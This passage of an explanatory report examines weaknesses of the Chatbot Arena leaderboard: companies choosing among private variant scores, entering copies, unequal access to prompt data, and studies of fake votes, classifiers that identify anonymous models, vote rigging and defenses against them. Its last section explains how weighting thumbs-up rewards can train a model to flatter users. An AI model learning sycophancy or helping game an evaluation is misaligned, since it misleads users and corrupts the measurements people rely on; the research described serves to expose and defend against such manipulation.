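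The procedure for unreleased models is still much the same as in 2025. Arena gives each variant its own anonymous label and collects at least 1,000 votes on it, unless the company withdraws it earlier. Arena then sends the results privately to the company and removes the variant from the site. The only limit on the number of variants is the site's capacity, which is large. Arena guarantees that at least one model in every battle is public and that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

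Companies can therefore still choose which scores to publish. The preliminary label indicates that luck may have affected a score, but the ranking doesn't show how many variants a company tried.

There are reasonable objections to publishing every private score. Buyers can't use an unreleased model, and companies might stop testing if their failures became public. Arena could avoid most of these problems by publishing only how many variants of each released model it had tested. Readers could then estimate how much of a narrow lead might be luck, and companies could keep the details of abandoned variants private.

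### Entering copies in the public ranking

Full publication would not solve the whole problem, because a company can also enter several near-identical models in the public ranking and advertise whichever does best. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this tactic under an assumption favorable to Arena, that the Bradley-Terry model describes voters perfectly and the only problem is the limited number of votes. Copies can help a company even when all voters share the same preferences, whereas in the earlier Borda example a third model could reverse the order of two others because voters disagreed.

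Entering a copy of a model gives the company another chance at a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues compare to an extra lottery ticket. The copy also adds an opponent for every other model, which slightly changes all the fitted scores and may help or hurt the company. The researchers proved that with enough models and enough votes per pair, the extra chance outweighs the effect of the added opponent, as long as the model has a reasonable chance of coming first and the company isn't already certain to win.

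In the simplest case, n companies each have one equally good model, so each has a 1/n chance of first place. If one company enters k copies, including the original, its chance becomes:

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten companies, a single entry gives a 10% chance. Three copies raise it to 25%, and ten copies to 53%.

To see how much copies would help on Arena, the researchers took its rankings from January 1, 2026 and treated the published scores as the models' true strengths. They then simulated votes with up to five copies of one model at a time. In the expert, coding and multi-turn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy moved some models up by about eight places on average. The models that gained most had many others with similar scores close to them. Gains were much smaller in the general text ranking, which has more votes. The very best models gained almost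 nothing because they had few places left to climb. Copies would therefore be most useful to a company whose model is in the crowded middle of a ranking, or to one seeking a better place in a specialized ranking.

A company can have several similar entries without cheating. According to Arena's changelog, five dated versions of Amazon's experimental Nova chat model joined the text ranking between October 2025 and March 2026. Each may have been a real improvement, but it also gave Amazon another chance at a lucky score.

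Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require Arena to detect copies. Each company has to rank its own models in advance. Arena then computes scores as usual, but if a model scores higher than one its company ranked above it, Arena lowers the higher score to match.

Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1510 and copy 2 scores 1522, Arena lowers copy 2 to 1510. If copy 1 scores 1522 and copy 2 scores 1510, both scores stand. Either way, the company's best score is the one copy 1 earned, so entering copy 2 doesn't help the company unless it knows in advance which copy will be lucky.

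In the simulations, this rule reduced the average gain from copies to almost zero, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. It also brought the overall ranking closer to the true one, because companies' knowledge of their own models corrected some of the noise. The ranking usually improved even when companies misordered their models, but very unreliable orderings made it worse.

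Companies may also have a reason to give the wrong order. For example, a company might have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could lead the ranking of open models. If it honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would also pull down the open one. Applying the rule separately within each ranking removes this incentive, but the order of two models could then differ between rankings, which would confuse readers. Another version ignores the company's order when two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, so a wrong order can't override clear evidence from the votes.

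Private testing could even be useful under this system, since it would help companies order their models correctly. Hays and colleagues add that Arena must not reuse the private votes in the public score. Arena can restrict a score to recent votes, as it did for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, but it doesn't state in its policy whether it eventually drops the votes from private tests.

The proposal has a serious gap because it assumes companies enter all their models at once, while on Arena they add models throughout the year. A company could enter one copy of a model, wait for its score, then enter another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until one got a lucky score. Arena could prevent this by never letting a company rank a new model above an old one, but then a real improvement could never score higher than the model it replaced.

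## Unequal access to voting data and the dispute over contamination

Private testing lets a company collect user prompts as well as choose among scores. Arena runs commercial models through their makers' programming interfaces (APIs), so every battle sends the user's prompt to the servers of the companies involved. A company with two dozen variants on the site collects far more prompts than a company with one model, and it can use them to prepare its next model. Singh and colleagues argue that this lets large companies fit their models to Arena without making them better in general. Arena replies that companies are learning what people like, and that this is the purpose of a preference test.

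### How a live test can leak

Contamination is possible on Arena even though it has no fixed questions to leak, because users may repeat old questions. A company can also use the prompts that reach its API to learn what kinds of questions to expect, and the votes that Arena releases or sells to learn what kinds of answers win.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked for repeated prompts in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It counted roughly 75% of each day's prompts as new, meaning they had no close match on any earlier day. When Arena also counted repeats within the same day, 65% of prompts were new, rising to 80% when it excluded people who had put the same prompt to several pairs of models. Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of the data, and Arena removes those duplicates when it computes the ranking. Other repeats were trick questions, such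 as how many r's are in "strawberry". These became more common in the week of August 8, 2024, when an updated GPT-4o came out.

Singh and colleagues studied 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the set by 20.1% on average and by 26.5% in March. Many of those duplicates may have come from people trying one question on several models. Prompts that recur from one month to the next are more useful to a developer. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% counting near-identical ones.

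If 9% of prompts are repeats, a model that wins half its battles could raise its win rate to 54.5% by learning to win every battle on a repeated prompt. That would add about 31 Arena points, a large gain among the current leaders. The actual gain would be much smaller, because most prompts, unlike a question about how many r's there are in "strawberry", have no single answer that all voters prefer.

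Old prompts probably help more by showing what people on Arena tend to ask. Singh and colleagues cite a released set of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. At the time, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so developers aiming for a high ranking had little reason to work on long documents. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) calls this kind of preparation "training on the test task". He distinguishes it from training on the test questions themselves, which is clearly a problem, because practicing the task can also legitimately improve a model.

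### Who gets the data

Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories. Arena had collected about three million votes by then, with two models in each battle, so OpenAI's share comes to roughly a million prompts or more.

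*The Leaderboard Illusion* also divided the data by license. Proprietary models received 61.4%, 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The study's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides barely disagree about the combined share.

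How much a developer learns from its battles also depends on who runs the model. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to use public data or ask Arena for up to 20% of the data on their models. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when the researchers tested three private variants instead of one. However, a company can't see from its API traffic which answer won the vote.

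Arena also shows some models much more often than others. The researchers collected about 150 battles a day in early 2025. For each company, they recorded the highest share of a single day's battles that included any one of its models.

| Company | Model | Battles in that day's sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
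| xAI | Anonymous-test (private) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | Gaia (private) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | Margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

These are the highest figures over many days and models, so luck inflates them, especially for companies with many models on the site. But luck can't account for a tenfold difference. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. Its policy also favored new models, and GPT-4.5's figure comes from the day after the date in the model's name. But not all new models appeared often. Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B, which dates from March 2025, was in only 5 of 151 battles on March 19.

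Arena's founders had proposed a different rule in their 2024 paper, which was to choose the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. If two pairs are equally unpredictable, the rule gives a pair with n votes a weight proportional to:

1/√n − 1/√(n + 1)

A pair of models with 100 votes would then be about 31 times as likely to be chosen for the next battle as a pair with 1,000. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena used this rule. Arena's April 2026 policy normally gives public models equal chances of selection, except that new and leading models get extra battles. Reweighting the votes can correct the scores for unequal selection, but it doesn't give developers the prompts they missed.

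### Retired models and changing prompts

A model stops collecting data when Arena retires it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing, with an average of ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. The researchers describe all 205 as silently removed, but their percentages by license add up only if the 205 include models on the official list. That would leave about 167 unannounced removals, still more than two-thirds of all public models. Between 88% and 89% of open models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

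Retiring old models is reasonable, since most visitors want to try current ones. But it can distort the scores of the models that remain if users' questions change afterward. Suppose users first ask for casual conversation and later mostly for code, and three models have these win rates:

| Pair | Casual conversation | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% |
| A against C | 60% | 80% |
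| B against C | 90% | 20% |

Each pair meets 100 times in each period. If C stays for both, A wins 240 battles, B wins 210 and C wins 150, and A's Bradley-Terry score is about 36 points higher than B's. If Arena retires C before the coding period, the only battles against C are the early ones, and B won far more of those than A did. B then leads A by about 44 points, even though A and B split their own battles evenly in both periods. Reweighting doesn't help, because there are no coding battles against C to weight more heavily.

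The win rates against C come from a four-model simulation by Singh and colleagues, in which retiring one model halfway through also changed the ranking. The example exaggerates the effect, since few real models are likely to go from losing 90% of battles against an opponent to winning 80%. But the researchers found that the mix of languages in real prompts did change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024 and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

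Fleisig and colleagues used recorded votes to test how the choice of models affects rankings. For 42% of models, including or leaving out one other model could raise their rank by at least one place. For 38% of models, the gain was larger than removing the same number of random battles could produce. Changing prompts need not be the cause, since a third model can also reorder two others when voters disagree. The shifts still show that which models stay affects ranks in practice.

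Singh and colleagues also warn that retirements could split the models into groups with no battles between them, in which case the votes couldn't determine how the groups compare. They showed this only in a simulation and gave no evidence that Arena's ranking had split this way. Retirements have since become easier to check, because LMArena began recording retired models in a public list on June 15, 2025, under its policy from that year.

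### The ArenaHard experiment

To find out how much Arena data can help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family on example conversations. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 166,000 examples in all. The copies differed only in their mix of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% coming from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction following, several languages, mathematics and code.

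The researchers then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's organizers had selected from the site. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
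| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain reported in the study's abstract. If voters had judged the answers as GPT-4o did, the gain would be worth about 200 Arena points. The researchers consider the result conservative because they did not try to find the best data mix or training settings, and some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data.

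"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a risk of overfitting, which it defines as doing well on familiar examples and worse on unfamiliar ones. But the MMLU scores are weak evidence of this. The model trained on the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points and scored higher than the one trained on less. A model can also get much better at explaining a bug or drafting a letter without learning more academic facts, so a flat MMLU score is consistent with both overfitting and a real improvement in answering people's questions.

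Memorized prompts probably explain little of the gain. If the model had won every battle on the 9% of prompts that recur from month to month and improved on nothing else, its win rate would have risen only from 23.5% to about 30%. Unless the training data contained far more than 9% of the 500 test prompts, the model must have learned something that also helped it on new prompts.

The experiment doesn't show what the model trained on Arena data learned from it. The model trained without that data may have seen too few ordinary requests, in which case conversations from another chatbot might have helped as much. If the Arena samples included answers from stronger models, imitating those answers could also explain part of the gain.

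### Overfitting or learning what people want

LMArena rejected the 112% figure as a claim about its own ranking, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. That description is correct, and the difference matters because AI judges have their own biases, including a preference for long answers. But Arena's organizers published ArenaHard themselves, and its ranking had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, so developers had good reason to use it to predict their Arena scores. The correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, though, so the experiment doesn't show how many points that model would have gained with real voters.

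Arena also argues that training on preferences is legitimate. In a post introducing the site, it told users that companies were learning from their votes which wording sounds more helpful, which code people prefer and what tone feels more human. Better code would also help people who use the models outside the site, though a more persuasive tone might not.

Arena points to its open datasets as evidence that everyone has a fair chance to learn from the votes. In July 2025, LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with their votes. Under its policy that summer, it also promised to publish every vote behind the public ranking, but only some of the prompts and answers. Without the answers, people can learn little about voters' tastes from a record of which model won. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena promises to release only a fraction of the data, and it gives companies conversation data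 from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models.

Companies can also pay for samples of user feedback through Arena's AI Evaluations service. The samples are meant for checking the evaluation results, and they can also show customers what voters reward. LMArena promised flexible pricing for nonprofits and developers of open-weight models, which should reduce the disadvantage for those with little money, but it doesn't help developers who never become customers.

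Dominguez-Olmedo wants Arena to release all its data. He argues that a cap on each company's data would leave the largest companies with what they had already collected, and that they could buy similar data elsewhere. If everyone had all the Arena data, extra data would be worth less. Full release seems the most direct way to equalize access, but users' conversations can contain private information, and Arena would be giving away part of what it sells. It also wouldn't settle whether training on the data improves models. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this, since in his view a high rank means only that Arena's community likes a model.

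The two readings imply different results for other users and tasks. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a fourth copy, trained on the same number of conversations from a different chatbot, and collect blind votes both on Arena and from a balanced panel such as HUMAINE's. Experts could check the answers for errors. If Arena data makes a model more useful in general, the gain should appear with both groups of voters, without more errors. If the gain mostly disappears outside Arena, the model has learned the tastes of Arena's voters. If the fourth copy gains just as much, Arena's data is not special, and unequal access to it matters less than Singh and colleagues fear. Neither their study nor Arena's reply includes such a test.

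### Tuning every model before the test

Another approach is to give every model the same preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Zhang and Hardt for the machine-learning conference ICML, studies this as a game. The organizer sets a benchmark's rules, and each developer then decides how much extra training to do for it. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training.

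Suppose first place is worth $5 million more than second, and the company in second place can overtake the leader with $1 million of training. It will spend the money, which gives the company it overtook a reason to train too. If that company gets far enough ahead, its rival is better off not spending. But then the leader can cut back as well, which gives the rival a reason to start training again.

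Chen and colleagues proved that the only possible stable outcome, in which no developer gains by changing its own plan, is one where nobody does extra training and the models rank in order of quality. It exists only if, for every rank r below first:

c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

Here eᵣ is the least extra training the model at rank r needs to overtake the one above it, c is the cost of that training, and R is the reward for each rank. According to the abstract, current benchmarks have no stable outcome, but the proof holds only if at least one model can overtake another for less than the higher rank is worth. That is plausible at the top of Arena, where models are often a few points apart and first place brings publicity.

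They propose that the organizer fine-tune every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Extra training has diminishing returns, so after enough of it, a developer gains little by adding more. The researchers tried this with different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without common tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, they estimated by extrapolating from fitted curves that it would take 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples. The difference is so large that even a substantial error in the estimate wouldn't change the conclusion for this test.

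The proof assumes that each model has a single underlying quality, and the experiment used size as a stand-in for it. Winogrande questions also have right answers, whereas Arena's voters disagree about what makes an answer good. To use the method, Arena would have to fine-tune every model on its votes, which it can't do with closed models unless their makers cooperate. It would then rank versions that customers can't buy. If voters reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, the tuning would teach that tone to every model.

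## Fake and strategic votes

Companies can raise their Arena scores within the rules by testing many variants or training on past votes. People willing to cheat can also cast votes that don't reflect their opinion, choose prompts that suit a favored model, or submit extra models that change how the others rank. Anyone with a browser can vote and write prompts, but only developers can submit models.

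Even someone with no connection to an AI company can profit from cheating, by betting on the rankings. Mousterou (2025) noted that the betting site Polymarket was using Arena's ranking to settle bets on which company would have the top AI model on January 31, 2025. On January 3, bettors gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance.

Arena's main protection against false votes is hiding the models' names until after the vote. Someone who wants to help model A can do little without knowing which answers are A's. This protection fails if the answers reveal which model wrote them, and it was never meant to stop people from choosing favorable prompts or submitting extra models.

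### Recognizing anonymous models

Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how easily a model can be identified from its answers. They reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024, and Arena's founders, Chiang, Angelopoulos and Stoica, became co-authors.

The simplest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it who it is, which revealed its name or maker more than 90% of the time. Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a name, so the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the words in each answer. On English prompts chosen in advance, it distinguished a given model's answers from other models' with 92% to 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only answer length, accuracy was 63% to 78%.

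That classifier had already seen dozens of answers from the same model to the same prompt. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained separate detectors for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each meant to work across many prompts. Given two answers to an Arena prompt, one of them from the target model, a word-based classifier picked the target's answer 71%, 89% and 85% of the time, respectively. Their detectors, which were small language models, did so 91%, 100% and 95% of the time. Most real battles don't include the target, so a detector on Arena would also have to avoid false alarms, which is harder than choosing between two answers.

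Image rankings have the same weakness, according to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025). *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) describes a way to recognize image models without training a classifier.

### Careless and arbitrary votes

Not all bad votes are dishonest. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) considered cheats who always vote for one model, careless voters who click at random, and honest voters whose choices are arbitrary because the question has no clear best answer.

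They took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and then replaced some of the votes. The table shows what happened to three models when 10% of the votes were bad.

| Model | Original rank | With random votes | With votes for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

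Random votes did not move the models in a consistent direction. Llama-2-13B fell two places when 5% of the votes were random, but rose five when 10% were. Much of this movement is probably due to chance, since the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. With more votes per model, random votes should reorder fewer models. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless.

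Zhao and colleagues studied arbitrary votes by asking four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and five aspects of the answers, including reasoning and writing style.

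Careful people disagree so much that a site can't assume a voter who disagrees with the others is careless or dishonest, which makes bad votes hard to filter out. Zhao and colleagues also argue against discarding arbitrary votes, because those votes carry information. If people can't agree on which of two answers is better, the models may be about equally good at that kind of question.

### The cost of moving a rank

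Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank. They simulated a cheater using 1.67 million stored Arena votes, assuming that the cheater recognized the favored model 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be present.

| Change in rank | False votes | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
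| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A few hundred votes could move a model one place, but an attacker had to open about 65 battles for each vote because any one model appeared so rarely. Opening that many battles makes the cheating easier to notice. Models near the bottom were easier to move, partly because they had fewer honest votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a cheat can change a favored model's rank by voting on other models, without waiting for the favored one to appear in a battle. This works because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together. Suppose A and B have each won 60 of 100 battles against C and have never met, so their scores are equal. If someone adds ten false wins for C over B, B has won 60 of 110, and A leads B by about 39 points without any new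 votes on A.

Min and colleagues added 20,000 false votes to about 1.7 million stored votes on 129 models. In the easiest setting for a cheater, with every model's name visible, voting only in the favored model's battles raised it by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. The favored model still gained five or six places when it appeared in none of the battles that received false votes.

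These were mostly older, low-ranked models, with an average starting rank of about 92. The researchers also ran a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a classifier that had to identify the models. Their two methods of voting in every battle raised the favored model by five and three places on average, compared with fewer than two for voting only in its own battles. Correcting the ranking for answer length did not prevent the gains.

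In later simulations, Oyarhoseini and colleagues manipulated rankings more efficiently by estimating each vote's effect on the gap to the next model. They moved models into or out of a chosen top group with an average of 74 changes, compared with 92 for the method from Min and colleagues.

### Favorable prompts and extra models

Fleisig and colleagues compared false votes with the two other kinds of manipulation, using a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They assumed a manipulator could add up to 10,000 votes or prompts, or ten models.

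The largest gain from false votes was 20 places, achieved by a method that recalculated the ranking before each vote. A much simpler rule raised models by up to 15 places, but it moved 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. Both results assume that the cheater always identifies the models correctly. The researchers' own detectors were right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight models, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for OpenAI's models, compared with 25% for guessing.

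In strategic prompting, the cheat asks questions in an area where the favored model does well and then votes honestly, without needing to know which model is which. In the simulation, adding battles in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and adding battles in Croatian raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. Choosing prompts by type, such as creative or mathematical questions, raised models by up to 14 places.

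The reported gains from choosing a language are probably too high. The researchers had no new votes in these languages, so they copied existing battles, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. They also picked each model's best result from about 40 languages, which favors lucky results, just as publishing the best of many private scores does. Copying a lucky result thousands of times makes it look like a real strength. This fits their finding that gains tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer battles. Models may also differ more in rare languages, so some of the effect could be real.

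Strategic nomination means adding models that make a rival look worse, instead of copies of the favored model. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, adding copies of C helps A against B, because the Bradley-Terry model behaves like a Borda count when voters disagree. Adding ten copies of whichever model helped most moved one model from 19th place to 4th, but most gained one to seven places. To do this in practice, a company would have to get Arena to accept ten near-identical entries without anyone objecting.

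In an extreme case, combining nomination and prompting raised one model by 45 places. Only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combination, while false votes alone raised more than 20 models by that much.

In all the simulations, false votes most easily moved models that had many others just above them. The top of the current Arena ranking also has many models with close scores.

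### How the simulations compare with the live ranking

Arena's text ranking, which passed 9 million votes in November 2026, is much larger than the data in most of these studies. Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their data from a quarter of the original to twice as much, and found that changing the same share of votes produced about the same gain. The number of votes needed for a given gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total. The largest gains in their study took up to 10% of the votes, which would be more than 900,000 in the text ranking. Some of Arena's specialized rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the data they studied.

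But a large total number of votes protects new models less. When the researchers enlarged the data, every model's votes grew in proportion, whereas a new model on Arena starts with none. Suppose a model has 4,000 votes from battles with equally strong opponents. About 120 extra wins would raise its score by 10 points, even if Arena had millions of votes on other models.

New models also appear in battles more often than older ones, so someone casting fake votes would need to open fewer battles to find one. On October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues had a program submit 100 prompts to the live site. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later, wrote 20% of the answers.

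### Logins, limits and unusual voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues measured defenses by how much they raise the cost of cheating:

cost = accounts × price per account + battles × price per battle + cost of recognizing the models

Without any defenses, the estimated total cost is at most $440, almost all of it for collecting answers to train the classifier. Arena already had some defenses, including bot detection and rate limits, and in January 2025 it was adding logins and further bot checks.

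Logins make each account harder to obtain, and rate limits increase the number of accounts a cheater needs. In the simulation, moving from fifth place to first took 206,000 battles. If each account could open 100 battles, the cheater would need 2,060 accounts. A limit of 10 would raise that to 20,600, but would also stop some keen, honest users. Logins may also drive away people who want to stay anonymous, which could change whose preferences Arena measures. The researchers calculated these figures but did not test how well logins work against real cheaters.

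They also suggested rejecting previously used prompts. Training a new classifier for each prompt would cost about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 battles. But this assumes that a classifier works only on prompts it has seen, and the one that Min and colleagues trained also worked on new prompts. When they tested it on 30 Arena answers from each of three models, it correctly identified 22 to 30 of them per model. Requiring new prompts would therefore cost a well-prepared cheat much less than $450,000.

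Another defense is to look for people who vote unusually. The site estimates how likely an ordinary voter would be to make each of a person's choices, then multiplies those probabilities. If the product is lower than for 99% of simulated ordinary voters, the site flags that person. This threshold also flags about 1% of honest voters, which would be nearly 4,800 people if Arena applied it to all 477,322 users in the stored data.

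The test caught simulated cheaters who voted at random in battles without their model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles, because their votes looked normal. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose these voters, because they would copy the errors, but it would also give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

Min and colleagues tried several similar defenses. Suspending people who made the same choice in 100 battles in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of cheating, but not from more varied voting. The test for unusual voters initially caught one of the two methods they simulated for voting in every battle. When they mixed some ordinary votes into that method, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%.

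They also discarded votes in which a model lost despite an expected win rate above 70%, but the promoted model still gained more than six places. The filter would also remove honest votes, because voters sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer. If model A wins 75% of honest votes against model B, removing B's wins would make A appear to win every time.

### Changing how votes count

Defenses against individual cheats don't help much against strategic prompting, because each vote can be honest. Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups, for example by language, and giving the groups equal weight. They also worked out a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each additional similar battle counts for less. They have not measured the effect of either method.

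Equal weights could make the problem worse if the groups differ greatly in size. With 40 languages, each would count for 2.5% of the ranking. In a language with only 20 battles, one vote would have 125 times the influence of an average vote in a set of 100,000, so a cheater could target the smallest group. The version that discounts similar battles may avoid this, since it doesn't give every group the same weight.

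For strategic nomination, Fleisig and colleagues did measure a defense, which they call harmonic reweighting. It first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head. It then gives more weight to wins by higher-ranked models:

weight of a win = (1 − β) + β / r

Here r is the winner's rank and β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0, all wins count equally, as in the standard method. At β = 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth as 0.325. The table shows how much ten added models could still raise another model's rank. The last column uses Kendall's tau to compare the corrected order with the original one.

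| β | Largest gain in places | Average gain in places | Match with original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain. A value of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it reduced both and changed the original order less. Even when nobody cheats, about 19 pairs of the 55 models change places at 0.5 (a tau of 0.974), compared with about 40 at 0.75 (a tau of 0.946). The differences in average gain are small, and all the results come from one set of votes, so the best value could be different on Arena.

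Reweighting also changes what the scores mean. Suppose the first- and second-ranked models each win half of their battles against each other. At β = 0.75, the second model's wins count only 0.625 each, so the even record looks like 62% to 38%, which gives the first model a lead of about 80 Arena points. Readers could no longer use score differences to predict how often voters would prefer each model. Arena could avoid this by publishing both the original and reweighted scores and checking any model whose rank differs greatly between them.

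### Whether anyone has manipulated the live ranking

No public evidence shows that false votes have changed a model's rank on the live site. In January 2025, Arena stated in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous forum user later claimed to have changed the ranking with automated votes and made money on a betting market. Arena disputed that such an attack would get past its defenses, and the user's claim remains unverified.

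Zhao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a public test in October 2024. Their program got past Arena's bot checks and submitted only tied votes, to avoid favoring any model. The site accepted these automated votes but may not have counted them, because Arena can also remove suspicious votes later. The other studies used stored votes to avoid interfering with the real ranking.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has cheated. Careful manipulation would look much like ordinary voting, and outsiders can't search for it properly because Arena releases only a fraction of its data. Arena could help by regularly publishing how many votes it discards as suspicious and how much the ranking changes without them.

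## Thumbs-up rates and engagement as training targets

AI companies also collect preference signals in their own products, such as thumbs-up clicks and return visits. While a vote on Arena changes a model's score, a click in a product can help decide which version the company releases or become part of the reward used to train the next one.

### From a click to a new model

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product, leaves others on the old one, and compares how the two groups rate and use it. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI runs such a test on a small number of ChatGPT users before releasing an update. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

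Developers can also use user feedback earlier, during reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following its written rules of behavior, and for pleasing users. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are:

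frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank and flattering answers score equally when w is one third. Training favors the frank answer below that value and the flattering answer above it. Near one third, a small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns, so it may learn to flatter people without anyone intending it.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early example of training on engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies for each turn, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. In one live test, this made conversations 51% longer than with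 the same chatbot without the reward model.

The researchers also compared three versions of the reward model over thirty days, each with its own group of new users. The table shows the change relative to users who had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
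| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Conversation length and return visits are therefore different kinds of engagement, and a company that optimizes session length may not get the loyal users it wants. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and return more often are enjoying themselves, which is reasonable for an entertainment app. But people may also keep talking because they are lonely or upset, and none of the study's measures would distinguish them from people having fun.

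### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

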